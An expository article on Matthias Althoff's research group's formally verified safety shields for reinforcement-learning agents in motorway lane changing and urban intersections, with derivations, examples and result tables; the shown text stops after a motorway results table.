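# Matthias Althoff's safety shields for reinforcement learning in autonomous driving and vessel navigation

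## Reinforcement learning, safety shields and set-based prediction

A safety shield is a verification step between a learning program and the machine it controls that lets through only actions it can prove safe. Matthias Althoff is Professor of Cyber-Physical Systems at the Technical University of Munich. According to TUM's *Prof. Dr. Matthias Althoff*, his research centres on formal methods for guaranteeing safety and correct operation. Hanna Krasowski took her doctorate in his group in 2024 and then moved to the University of California, Berkeley. Althoff and Krasowski worked with Xiao Wang and other colleagues to build shields for lane changing on motorways (2020), for urban intersections (2022) and for ships that meet on the open sea (2024). Krasowski's dissertation, *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), collects this work.

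### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each time step it receives a description of its situation, the state. For a car, the state might hold its own speed and the distances to its neighbours. The agent picks an action, such as braking or changing lane, the simulated or real world moves on by one step, and a number comes back: the reward, which is high if the step helped with the task. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so as to maximise the expected sum of rewards,

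$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. The policy starts out random, and during training the agent keeps trying random actions in case one of them turns out better than what it already does. This is exploration, and it explains why researchers train driving agents mostly in simulation. A car that explores will sooner or later steer into the car beside it.

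The common remedy is to penalise collisions in the reward. This reduces collisions, but the agent maximises expected reward, where a rare collision counts for little. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points and a tight merge ends in a collision once in 10,000 attempts. The penalty then lowers the expected value of merging by only 0.1 points, so an agent that gains half a point by arriving earlier will merge. A larger penalty raises the gain needed to justify merging, but a very large one can make standing still the best policy.

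Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) describe further weaknesses of reinforcement learning in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A hand-written reward can omit something important, and the agent will then exploit the omission. Even with a flawless reward, the trained policy can fail in states it did not encounter in training. Test driving cannot settle whether a system is safe either. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, cites an estimate that it would take 7.99 billion test kilometres to demonstrate with 95% confidence that a system is 20% better than human drivers on fatalities. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night at 75 km/h would need about twelve years to cover that distance.

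### Replacement, projection and masking

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "shield" to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They took the idea from earlier work by Bloem and others on attaching a component to a system that enforces safety properties at runtime. They compute the shield before training from a formal specification and a coarse finite-state model of the environment, and it forbids an action only if that action could endanger safety. In their example, a car is heading for a cliff. Braking at the edge is too late, so the shield has to reject actions that are harmless now but would make an accident unavoidable later.

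On a real road, positions and speeds vary continuously and nobody can list all the situations beforehand. Althoff's group therefore verifies actions online, in the vehicle's current situation. Krasowski and colleagues write the check as a function $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if the shield can verify action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The shield may reject a safe action, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

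There are three ways to use such a check. Suppose the ego vehicle (the car the agent controls) is closing in on a slower lorry. The agent can choose any acceleration between −8 and +3 m/s², but the shield can verify only values from −8 to −1, and the agent would otherwise choose +2.

- **Replacement** discards the +2 and executes a verified action that has no relation to it, for example a random draw from the safe range or a braking manoeuvre prepared in advance.
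- **Projection** executes the verified action closest to the proposal, here −1.
- **Masking** computes the safe range first and offers the agent nothing else, so that +2 never comes up.

With a short list of discrete actions, masking is simple. The shield deletes the unsafe entries and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one:

$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}.$$

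If the policy $\pi$ gives "change left" a probability of 0.5, "keep lane" 0.3 and "brake" 0.2, and the left lane is unsafe, the agent keeps its lane with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4.

Krasowski and colleagues compared how well agents learn with action replacement, projection and masking on two standard control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves only in a vertical plane. They trained five configurations of common learning algorithms, each with ten random seeds, and gave all three methods the same set of provably safe states, so that the methods differed only in how they treated the agent's actions. No shielded agent violated the safety specification, while agents trained without a shield still did so after their learning had levelled off. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest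 average reward on the quadrotor, the harder task, and required the shield to intervene less often than projection or masking did.

Penalizing the agent each time the shield intervened improved both replacement and projection, and raised their reward above the average of the baseline agents. The penalties help the agent learn, but the safety proof depends only on the shield.

This ranking should not be applied to traffic, because neither task includes another moving agent. Masking was also at a disadvantage, because the version tested for continuous actions works only if the safe actions form a box centred in the full range of actions, which can exclude many safe actions. For discrete actions, the paper reports that masking performs well and is easy to build, with computation time that grows in proportion to the number of actions. The car and ship agents choose from short lists of manoeuvres,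 and all three systems use masking.

Projection did badly partly because of action aliasing, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues later explained in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). In the lorry example, proposals of 0, +1 and +2 all become −1 and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot learn that 0 was the least bad. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction makes the rewards differ. The paper's experiments compare projection that treats the shield as part of the environment with projection that builds it into the policy. Aliasing does more damage in the policy version, but with suitable remedies that version matches or beats the other on a range of tasks. It is still unknown whether projection with such remedies would outperform replacement.

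### Predicting every lawful motion

A shield must be able to tell safe actions from unsafe ones, which in traffic depends on what other road users do next. Absolute safety, meaning no collisions at all, is impossible because a stationary car cannot prevent another driver from hitting it from behind. In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) therefore aim for legal safety, which requires the ego vehicle not to cause an accident and to stay clear of everything others may lawfully do. Passive safety, a weaker notion from robotics, only requires the robot to be at rest when a collision happens. This suits a slow robot in a warehouse, but on a road it would allow a car to stop where the driver behind has no chance of avoiding it.

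Set-based prediction lets a computer check legal safety. It computes every position another road user could reach, given stated limits on how that user can move.

The calculation starts with a bound on acceleration. For example, a car driving at 20 m/s might be able to accelerate, brake or swerve at no more than 8 m/s² in any direction. At constant velocity, it would travel $20t$ metres in $t$ seconds, and it can deviate from that point by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 8\cdot t^2$ metres. Its reachable set of positions is therefore a disc with a radius of 4 metres after one second and 16 metres after two. Uncertainty in the measured starting position enlarges the disc.

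A disc 32 metres across covers every lane of an ordinary motorway, so this bound is useless for planning on its own. Koschi and Althoff also assume that other vehicles stay on the road and in lanes open to them, do not reverse, respect priority, and drive no faster than the speed limit times an adjustable factor that allows for mild speeding. Engine power further limits their acceleration at high speed. Each group of bounds gives its own reachable set, and the overlap of these sets contains every motion that respects all the bounds. Adding rules one at a time therefore tightens the prediction without losing the guarantee, and the prediction is larger but still valid if a rule is left out.

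The reachable set describes the vehicle's centre. The algorithm enlarges this set by the vehicle's length and width, for all the headings it could have, to get the occupancy, which is the area the vehicle's body could cover. It does this for whole time intervals because checking only isolated instants could miss a collision that happens between them. Finally, it checks whether the ego vehicle's planned occupancy overlaps any predicted occupancy in any interval. If there is no overlap, the plan is free of collisions for every behaviour within the bounds.

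The motorway system builds on SPOT, the group's software for this prediction. Koschi and Althoff also ran their method in a BMW 7 series test car, where it was fast enough for replanning 50 times a second.

Most prediction methods instead estimate the path that another driver will most likely take, or a probability distribution over paths. Koschi contrasts the two approaches with a scene in which pedestrians walk along the pavement while a car approaches from the other direction. The most likely outcome is that everyone continues at constant speed. Planning for this outcome gives a smooth ride, but if a pedestrian steps into the road, the ego vehicle may be unable to stop in time. If the prediction included everything physically possible, the ego vehicle could never pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road, because that car could always swerve across the centre line. Koschi's set of acceptable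 behaviours therefore includes only those that are both physically possible and lawful.

### Why one safe step leads to the next

A prediction covers a few seconds, but a guarantee has to hold for the whole drive. Invariably safe sets and fail-safe plans extend the guarantee beyond the prediction. An invariably safe set contains the states from which the ego vehicle can stay safe indefinitely. Krasowski's example is a car far enough behind another to stop safely even if the one in front brakes as hard as it can. A fail-safe plan is a manoeuvre, verified in advance, that brings the vehicle into such a state.

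The guarantee then follows by induction. The vehicle starts in a state for which it has a verified fail-safe plan. When the agent proposes an action, the shield checks whether the resulting motion is safe and whether a fail-safe plan exists from the state where that motion ends. If both checks succeed, the vehicle carries out the action and stores the new plan. If either fails, the shield tries another action, and if none passes, the vehicle executes the plan it already has. That plan is still valid because the shield verified it against everything the other vehicles could do within the bounds, which includes what they have done since. Every step therefore ends with a valid plan, and because each plan leads into an invariably safe set, the vehicle is still safe when the plan ends.

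In the notation of Krasowski and colleagues, $\varphi(s,a)=1$ requires every state reachable through $a$ to be safe and to offer at least one verified action. The safety argument does not depend on how well the agent has learned, so it holds at the start of training, when the policy is still random, as well as after training ends.

It does need a suitable safe set, which is hard to find in moving traffic because a place where the car can safely stop now may be in another road user's path ten seconds later. For projection methods that plan into such a set, Krasowski and colleagues knew of no straightforward way to make the induction hold when obstacles move. The motorway, intersection and ship systems each handle this by relying on the rules of their own kind of traffic.

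### What every proof assumes

The bounds have to enclose what vehicles really do. For the ego vehicle, engineers can check this with a reachset conformance test. They take a recorded drive, start the model in the recorded initial state, feed it the recorded steering and acceleration commands, and compute the reachable set. If any measured state lies outside that set, the model is too narrow, and the engineers widen its disturbance bounds until the set contains the whole recording. The same check works for recordings of other road users, with assumed limits on their motion in place of known commands. Passing the test shows that the model covers the recorded behaviour, but not that it covers manoeuvres missing from the recordings.

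Some of the bounds on other road users' predicted behavior come from traffic law, but people break the law. Koschi and Althoff's method loosens or drops a constraint for any vehicle observed violating it. This corrects the next prediction, but the existing fail-safe plan is still based on the old one.

The shield also needs the positions of other traffic participants. In principle, the theory allows for measurement error up to a known maximum, and Koschi and Althoff also insert phantom vehicles where the sensors cannot see. But the proof holds only if the real error stays within that maximum. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a real vehicle would need a perception system with verified error bounds.

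Finally, the proofs assume that verification takes no time. At 30 m/s, a car travels three metres during a 0.1-second computation, so it is no longer in quite the state that the shield verified. Krasowski identifies this as a gap in the group's methods and proposes "anytime" verification, which can return a usable answer whenever time runs out.

Of these conditions, the choice of bounds has the most direct effect on how the vehicle drives. If the engineers halve the acceleration limit in the earlier example to 4 m/s², the radius of the disc after two seconds shrinks from 16 metres to 8, leaving gaps that the agent can use. But a driver who brakes at 6 m/s² can then leave the predicted set, and the safety proof no longer holds for that encounter. If they raise the limit for safety, the predicted occupancies grow until the shield rejects merges that any human driver would make, and in the extreme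 case it only allows the vehicle to stand at the roadside. Krasowski suggests combining set-based with probabilistic prediction to soften this trade-off, but leaves how to do so within a shield to future work.

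## Changing lanes on the motorway

An invariably safe state is easy to find on a motorway because all traffic moves in one direction and a car that is far enough behind the car ahead can maintain that distance indefinitely. Safety here means that the ego vehicle causes no collision.

In *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing*, Mirchevska, Pek, Althoff and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to stay close to a desired speed on simulated motorways. The agent received 13 numbers describing its situation and could choose only lane changes that a formal check had verified. It caused no collisions and outperformed a complex rule-based driver. However, masking actions in this way leaves the agent with nothing to choose when the check rejects every action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang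 and Althoff (2020) added a verified cruise controller as the fail-safe plan for this case.

### How the shield checks one decision

The agent must reach a goal area further down the motorway, possibly in another lane. Its state is 16 numbers: the distance and relative speed of up to six vehicles within 150 metres, its own speed and acceleration, and its distance to the goal along and across the road. It has four high-level actions: change left, change right, continue in the lane, or stay in the lane under the cruise controller. The system reserves the cruise controller for emergencies, so in normal driving the agent chooses among the other three.

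Each decision then goes through these steps:

1. The shield removes any lane change that would take the car off the road.
2. For each remaining action, a planner generates candidate trajectories of up to 2.7 seconds, varying their duration, final speed and sideways offset. It discards those the car could not physically drive and uses a cost function to pick the best of the rest. A lane change takes 2 seconds, so the longest trajectories include 0.7 seconds in the new lane.
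3. The shield appends full braking to the end of the trajectory. The car never drives this part. It serves only to check that the trajectory ends in an invariably safe state.
4. SPOT, the group's prediction software, computes the occupancies of the surrounding vehicles, and the shield compares them with the ego vehicle's occupancy in every time interval. A single overlap makes the action unsafe.
5. The shield passes the agent a mask with a 1 for every verified action and a 0 for every other. If the mask contains only zeros, the cruise controller takes over.

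Suppose the ego vehicle is in the right-hand lane behind a lorry while a faster car approaches on the left. The shield rules out changing right, which would leave the road, and changing left, because the faster car could reach the same stretch of lane within the 2.7 seconds. Staying in lane is allowed if the ego vehicle could still brake behind the lorry at the end of the trajectory, and it is then the agent's only option. If the lorry is too close for that, the mask is empty and the cruise controller increases the gap.

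An agent that has begun a lane change has to finish it. Its other actions become available again only when the car's centre is within a quarter of a lane width of the new centreline and its heading is within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of the lane's direction.

The cruise controller comes from *Provably-Correct and Comfortable Adaptive Cruise Control* (Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek, 2020). It combines an ordinary controller, tuned for comfort, with a verified emergency controller that takes over whenever the ordinary one is about to violate the safe distance. A vehicle that can switch on the cruise controller is already in an invariably safe state, so the safety guarantee extends beyond the 2.7 seconds.

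The controller's guarantee has an exception for cut-ins, where another car enters the lane without leaving a safe distance. The ego vehicle must then restore the distance within a set time, provided the other car does not brake harder than an assumed limit. If a collision is already unavoidable, the controller brakes fully to reduce the impact. A crash after such a cut-in does not count as caused by the ego vehicle.

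### How much distance is enough

The distance a following car needs depends on its speed $v_f$, the speed $v_l$ of the car ahead, the maximum deceleration $a$ and the reaction time $t$:

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v_f^2-v_l^2}{2a}+v_f\,t.$$

A car braking at $a$ from speed $v$ needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop. The first term is therefore the difference between the two cars' stopping distances, and the second is the distance the following car travels before its brakes engage. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff set $a$ to 11.5 m/s², based on mid-size cars such as the BMW 320i, and the delay $t$ to 0.32 seconds. If both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the first term is zero and the safe distance is $30\times0.32=9.6$ metres, roughly two car lengths.

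At equal speeds the braking term cancels for any $a$ that both cars share. But if the leader can brake at 11.5 m/s² and the follower at only 8, the leader stops within $900/23\approx39.1$ metres, while the follower needs $900/16\approx56.3$ metres plus the 9.6 metres it covers while reacting. The follower therefore has to start about 26.7 metres behind. With a gap of 9.6 metres, which is safe according to the formula, it would crash into the leader.

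The lower figure is realistic. Althoff and Lösch (2016), in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow While Guaranteeing A Safe Distance?*, derived the formula for two cars that brake equally hard, and they used 8 m/s² for a good, dry road. The formula uses the same braking limit for both cars, so a high value is a cautious assumption about the car in front but a dangerous one about the ego vehicle. The cruise controller's specification is stricter because it requires safety even when the car ahead can brake harder than the ego vehicle.

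Comparing stopping points is enough only if the follower brakes no harder than the leader. Otherwise, the cars can collide before they stop. Althoff and Lösch give the example of a leader at 20 m/s that brakes at only 3 m/s², with a follower 20 metres behind at 30 m/s that brakes at 10 m/s² after a one-second delay. Going by stopping distances alone, the follower would stop nearly 12 metres behind the leader, but the cars touch after just under two seconds, while both are still moving.

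Althoff and Lösch used recordings of American traffic to examine the common worry that a car keeping a safe distance leaves a gap that invites others to cut in. On US Highway 101, 61% of the following distances they analysed were unsafe for a human driver, whom they assumed to need 2 seconds to brake fully. Only 1.1% were unsafe for an automated car with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, so such a car can mostly drive safely at the distances people already keep. However, just after another car had merged in front, 14.1% of the gaps were too short even for the automated car.

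### Masking and the learning algorithm

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff chose their learning algorithm by comparing three candidates without the shield. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) reached the goal in 93.5% of test scenarios, compared with 91.8% for ACER and 89.7% for the deep Q-network, the type of algorithm Mirchevska and colleagues had used. PPO also trained in about half the time the Q-network needed.

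PPO collects experience with the current policy and then improves the policy in small steps. To keep the steps small, it tracks how much more likely each chosen action has become:

$$r=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}.$$

When an action turns out better than expected, PPO raises its probability, but the objective stops increasing once the ratio of the new probability to the old passes a limit, typically 1.2. The paper argues that masking leaves this objective and its gradient unchanged because the agent only selects safe actions, and masking does not alter their probabilities.

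The second premise is wrong, because masking rescales the probabilities of the safe actions. Take three actions in a state where changing right is unsafe:

| | Change left | Keep lane | Change right (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| New policy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Old policy, masked | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| New policy, masked | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Without the mask, the ratio for changing left is $0.25/0.20=1.25$, which is over the limit. With the mask it is $0.50/0.50=1$, because the car's behaviour has not changed at all. In general,

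$$r_{\text{masked}}=r\cdot\frac{Z_{\text{old}}}{Z_{\text{new}}},$$

where $Z$ is the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to safe actions. The two ratios agree only if the update leaves that total unchanged. The paper's own sampling rule, which adds random noise to the scores of the safe actions and takes the highest, already draws from the rescaled probabilities. The group's later survey by Krasowski and colleagues also defines the masked policy with rescaling.

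The difference can affect learning. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved that an update using the rescaled probabilities follows the true gradient of the masked policy. They compared this update with a "naive" version, which samples with the mask but updates as if there were no mask, by training agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game. Taken literally, the derivation in the lane-change paper describes the naive version. On the largest map, naive agents needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for agents with the correct update, and their policies changed far more abruptly between updates. On the smallest map, the naive agents collected more reward. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) found the correct version clearly better in the full game.

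The motorway agent has only four actions, so it may have lost little from this. Its safety does not depend on how the update treats unsafe actions, because the mask gives them a probability of zero.

### Tests on recorded traffic

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff trained and tested their agent on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Their data covered 5.1 hours of traffic at six locations with two or three lanes per direction. For each scenario, they removed one car from a recording, started the agent in that car's initial state, and made the car's final position the goal area. Each scenario lasts about 12.5 seconds. They used a random 80% of the scenarios for training and the rest for testing.

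The reward gives the agent 100 points for reaching the goal and deducts 100 for a collision. The agent also gains a point for every metre it gets closer to the goal and 5 points for being in the goal's lane. It loses points for falling below the safe distance, with a penalty of 10 at half that distance and 90 at a tenth of it. The reward therefore gave the baseline agents a strong incentive to avoid collisions even without a shield.

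The researchers trained two kinds of neural network, each with and without the shield. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) reacts only to the current state, while the long short-term memory network (LSTM) can retain information from earlier steps. They also tested the shield-trained agents without the shield, and the others with it. For shield-trained agents tested without the shield, the paper reports only that goal-reaching rates fell by 25% and 62%, so those two entries are approximate.

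| Network | Shield in training | Shield in test | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no | no | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| LSTM | yes | yes | 0% | 87.5% |
| LSTM | yes | no | 23% | about 70% |
| LSTM | no | yes | 0% | 87% |
| MLP | no | no | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| MLP | yes | yes | 0% | 75.4% |
| MLP | yes | no | 27% | about 36% |
| MLP | no | yes | 0% | 87% |

When the agents were trained and tested with the shield, the ego vehicle caused no collisions, but the share of goals reached fell by 7.5 percentage points for the LSTM and 21.7 for the MLP. The paper calls the shielded agents' ability to reach the goal "comparable" to that of the baseline agents, which is fair for the LSTM but generous for the MLP.

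The shielded agents' average speeds almost matched those of the human drivers they replaced, so slow driving did not cause them to fall behind. The agents never violated the safe distance, but the human drivers did, so some goals may have been reachable in time only by driving closer to other cars than the shield allows. The authors add that in dense traffic, where the predicted occupancies leave little free road, the agents drive more cautiously than people.

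These percentages are a poor measure of lane changing. The human drivers made only 0.1 lane changes per scenario, so an agent could reach most goals by staying in its lane. The paper does not report separate results for goals in another lane. A loss of 7.5 points might be spread across all the tasks or include most of those that required a lane change.

The recorded cars also do not react to the ego vehicle. If it brakes, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and may hit it. The researchers therefore excluded scenarios with collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause, such as rear-end collisions where it was hit from behind. This fits their definition of safety, but they do not say how many scenarios they excluded. A more cautious car might be hit from behind more often, and the results would not show it. The recordings also cannot show whether real drivers would make room for a merging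 car, which might let the shielded agents reach more goals.

### Training with the shield or adding it later

Without the shield, the agents that had trained with it collided in about a quarter of the scenarios. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff explain that these agents had never experienced dangerous situations or the resulting penalties, so they had not learned to avoid such situations. This is consistent with Huang and Ontañón's work on masking. They showed that the correct update sends no learning signal to the score of a masked action, so a network that gives a high score to swerving into an occupied lane gets no correction while the shield blocks that action. Their game agents also did worse without the mask after training, and on the largest map the average reward fell from 40 to about 17.

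Agents that trained without the shield and used it only during testing reached the goal in 87% of scenarios and caused no collisions. The LSTM did equally well when it trained with the shield, so its entire drop in success rate comes from the shield forbidding certain manoeuvres at test time. The MLP lost about 10 percentage points for the same reason and another 12 from training with the shield.

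The authors suggest that the LSTM did better because it can remember, for example, how other cars have been accelerating. But the MLP trained without the shield also reached 87% once it had the shield, so a network without memory can drive well with it. The additional loss must have arisen during training, though it could also be chance, since the paper reports only one agent of each kind.

Training with the shield took one million steps instead of three million, but about 16 times as much computation, because the average step took 5.46 seconds with the shield and 0.112 seconds without it. Run one after another, the steps would take 63 days with the shield and about four days without it, although PPO can run many of them in parallel. Most of the extra time goes into generating trajectories for every possible action and comparing them with the predicted occupancies, whereas an unshielded agent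 generates only the trajectory of its chosen action.

For an agent that trains entirely in simulation, these results support adding the shield after training. This takes a fraction of the computation, and the agents reached at least as many goals, except for the LSTM agent, which reached negligibly fewer. An agent that learns on a real road needs the shield from the first step. The 2020 implementation was far too slow for that, since it took 5.46 seconds to check 2.7 seconds of driving.

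Simpler masks avoid most of this work. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) masks lane changes for heavy lorries with a rule based on the gaps to surrounding vehicles, their relative speeds and the time the lorry spends across both lanes. The rule reduces the risk of a collision but does not cover everything the other drivers could lawfully do.

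## Crossing urban intersections

On a motorway, a car that keeps its distance can always brake to safety in its own lane. At an intersection, this is not enough because the car may stop in the path of crossing traffic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) therefore also requires the shield to keep the ego vehicle out of any stretch of intersection that another car could occupy at the same time.

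### Actions and fail-safe manoeuvres

Each regular action combines three choices: a lane (change left, stay, change right), a direction at the next intersection (left, straight on, right) and one of seven accelerations (0, ±1, ±2 or ±4 m/s²). This gives 3 × 3 × 7 = 63 actions. The 64th action is the fail-safe plan left over from the previous decision. The agent normally chooses a new action every 0.4 seconds, based on 40 numbers that include its distance to the intersection and the distances and speeds of up to six approaching cars. The agent loses 10 points whenever no regular action passes the check and the fail-safe plan takes over, and 50 points for a collision.

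The shield first discards actions that make no sense, such as changing into a lane that does not exist. For each remaining action, a planner generates a 0.4-second trajectory and appends one of two fail-safe manoeuvres:

- **Brake:** decelerate as hard as possible to a standstill.
- **Clear:** accelerate as hard as possible until the car has completely left the intersection, then brake to a standstill.

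The whole plan, including the appended manoeuvre, must pass a lane check and an intersection check.

The lane check uses an invariably safe braking set. For a car at position $s$ along its lane with speed $v$, the set requires

$$s \le s_j - \Delta_{\text{safe}}(v, b_j) \quad\text{and}\quad v \le v_{\max}$$

for every vehicle $b_j$ ahead, where $s_j$ is any position that vehicle could occupy, $\Delta_{\text{safe}}$ is the safe distance and $v_{\max}$ is the speed limit. For a lane change, the plan must also be safe with respect to all vehicles in the target lane. The braking set is only part of the full invariably safe set, because it leaves out situations in which the car could save itself by swerving. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff accepted this loss to keep the computation fast enough for training. Unlike the motorway shield, this one can abort a lane change that is no longer safe to continue.

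For each car within 50 metres of the ego vehicle, the intersection check finds the conflict zone, where any lane that car could follow overlaps the ego vehicle's lane. SPOT computes the earliest time $t_{cz}$ at which the other car could reach the zone, and the shield treats the zone as occupied from then until the end of the plan. A plan therefore passes only if the ego vehicle leaves the zone before $t_{cz}$ or stops in front of it, which is why the shield needs both fail-safe manoeuvres.

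### One crossing with an approaching car

Suppose the ego vehicle is 4.5 metres long and driving at 5 m/s (18 km/h), with its front 3 metres from a single crossing lane. The conflict zone is 3 metres long. Another car is 21 metres from the zone and approaching at 14 m/s (50 km/h), the highest speed the prediction allows, so it could arrive in 1.5 seconds.

The agent chooses to go straight on at constant speed. In the first 0.4 seconds, the ego vehicle covers 2 metres. If it then brakes at 8 m/s², it needs another $5^2/(2\cdot 8)\approx1.6$ metres to stop and ends up about half a metre inside the zone, so the braking plan fails. If it instead accelerates at 8 m/s², its rear leaves the zone after another 8.5 metres, which takes 0.96 seconds. The vehicle is clear after 1.36 seconds in total, just before the other car could arrive. The action passes if the road beyond is free for long enough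 to stop from 12.7 m/s.

If the other car were only 14 metres away, it could arrive in one second, and driving on at constant speed would fail with both manoeuvres. Slowing at 1 m/s² would fail too, but slowing at 2 or 4 m/s² would let the ego vehicle stop just short of the zone. The agent could choose only between those two accelerations.

The 8 m/s² in this example is the limit Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff set for every vehicle's acceleration and braking. It is realistic for braking on a dry road, but a car that accelerates this hard reaches 100 km/h in 3.5 seconds. At a more ordinary 3 m/s², the ego vehicle would need 1.64 seconds to clear the zone, by which time the other car could be there, so the shield would have approved an unsafe action. A shield for an ordinary car would need a lower limit for acceleration than for braking, and would then allow fewer crossings.

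### Results at three sites in Aachen

The experiments used inD, a set of drone recordings of German intersections. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff made about 5,000 scenarios from two four-way intersections in Aachen (Bendplatz and Frankenburg) and a T-junction at Heckstraße. They built them the same way as the motorway scenarios and used 70% for training and 30% for testing.

At each site they trained an agent with the full shield and a baseline agent, for which they removed only the meaningless actions. In an ablation study, they also trained agents with only one of the two checks to find out what each check contributes. The table gives goal-reaching rates on the test scenarios, with collision rates in brackets. The collision rates count only collisions that the ego vehicle caused.

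| Site | Baseline | Lane check only | Intersection check only | Full shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bendplatz | 65.9% (4.1%) | 75.8% (1.9%) | 43.3% (4.5%) | 29.9% (0%) |
| Frankenburg | 44.4% (7.2%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 25.3% (0%) |
| Heckstraße | 75.0% (1.4%) | 71.2% (2.4%) | 51.7% (2.4%) | 28.8% (0%) |

The full shield prevented every collision that the ego vehicle could have caused, but it lowered the goal-reaching rate by 36.0, 19.1 and 46.2 percentage points. On the motorway, the rate fell by 7.5 points for the better of the two networks.

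The lane check alone raised the goal-reaching rate by about 10 percentage points at both four-way intersections and reduced collisions there. Althoff and his coauthors think the agent learns better when it has fewer and safer actions to choose from. They present this as a general result, but at Heckstraße the agent with the lane check reached fewer goals than the baseline agent and collided more often. That site had only about 290 test scenarios, so the collision rates correspond to roughly seven crashes with the lane check and four for the baseline, a difference that could easily be chance.

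The two checks together lost far more points than their separate effects would suggest. At Bendplatz, the lane check alone gained 9.9 points and the intersection check alone lost 22.6, but the combination lost 36.0. A likely reason is that the same plan has to pass both checks. With the intersection check alone, the ego vehicle may clear the intersection by accelerating towards a queue on the far side. The lane check forbids this, so the vehicle has to wait until both the intersection and the road beyond it are free.

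Training a fully shielded agent for 500,000 steps took about 24 hours on a single processor thread, or 0.17 seconds per step. The motorway shield had needed 5.46 seconds per step. The two systems performed different tasks, so the comparison is not controlled, but the simpler fail-safe manoeuvres made training practical.

### Why the car waits

Krasowski attributes most of the loss to the ego vehicle waiting until the intersection is certain to be free, because the check ignores right of way. In the example above, the shield would block the conflict zone even if the other car had a give-way sign. An oncoming car that could turn left across the ego vehicle's path also creates a conflict zone, even though it would have to yield. In steady traffic, the next car may come within range before the last one has passed, so the agent runs out of time at an intersection that a human driver with priority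 would cross.

Koschi and Althoff's prediction method can already include the assumption that other drivers respect priority. Adding this assumption would open many of the blocked zones, but the ego vehicle would have no guaranteed protection from a driver who fails to yield. Legal safety permits this risk because the other driver would be at fault.

Krasowski sees the loss as a limit of defining safety only through safe and unsafe sets of states. Such a definition can forbid the car from being in a certain place at a certain time, but traffic rules also specify who has to act, in response to what, and in which order. This limit motivated her work with temporal logic, a formal language for such sequences, which she applied to the traffic rules for ships.

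The measured loss is probably an underestimate because it leaves out inD's fourth site, a more complex T-junction at Neuköllner Straße. The researchers excluded this site because the shielded agent mostly stopped at the intersection and could not reach its goal without taking signs and traffic lights into account. They report that preliminary experiments there support the idea that traffic rules would make the agent less cautious, but they give no figures.

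They also removed all pedestrians and cyclists, who are among the main hazards of city driving, and gave the agent exact positions and speeds with nothing hidden from view. They discarded scenarios that did not start in an invariably safe state and those in which another vehicle appeared close to the ego vehicle during the first planning cycle. The first exclusion is legitimate because the induction behind the guarantee needs a safe start. The second removes a problem that a real car would face whenever a vehicle emerged from behind a building or a parked van.

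### Correcting the steering and acceleration directly

The motorway and intersection shields both limit the agent to a fixed list of manoeuvres. Two other systems from the group let the agent choose steering and acceleration freely and then correct its choice. These two ran only on motorway traffic, so they do not show whether finer control would shorten the wait at an intersection.

Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, used a function $h$ that is positive when the car is safe and falls to zero at the edge of the safe set. For the car ahead, $h$ is the gap minus the safe distance. The shield requires

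$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h,$$

so the margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but more and more slowly as it runs out. With the default value of $\gamma=3$ per second, a 10-metre margin may shrink by up to 30 metres per second and a 1-metre margin by only 3. At zero it may not shrink at all. Similar conditions cover the car behind, lane boundaries, the speed limit and tyre grip. An optimiser then finds the steering and acceleration closest to the agent's proposal that satisfy them all, which makes this a projection method.

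Sometimes no action satisfies every condition, for example after another car has cut in illegally. The shield then requires only that the ego vehicle and the car behind do not collide, instead of requiring a full safe distance between them. It also gives the ego vehicle more time to restore the safe distance in front.

Wang trained the agents on recordings from highD, the motorway dataset used in 2020, and tested them on other highD recordings and in SUMO, a simulator in which the other cars react to the ego vehicle. One of the shielded agents received a penalty proportional to the size of each correction.

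| Agent | highD: goal reached | highD: collisions | SUMO: goal reached | SUMO: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.4% | 3.1% | 88.0% | 0.9% |
| Shield | 93.2% | 0% | 68.8% | 0% |
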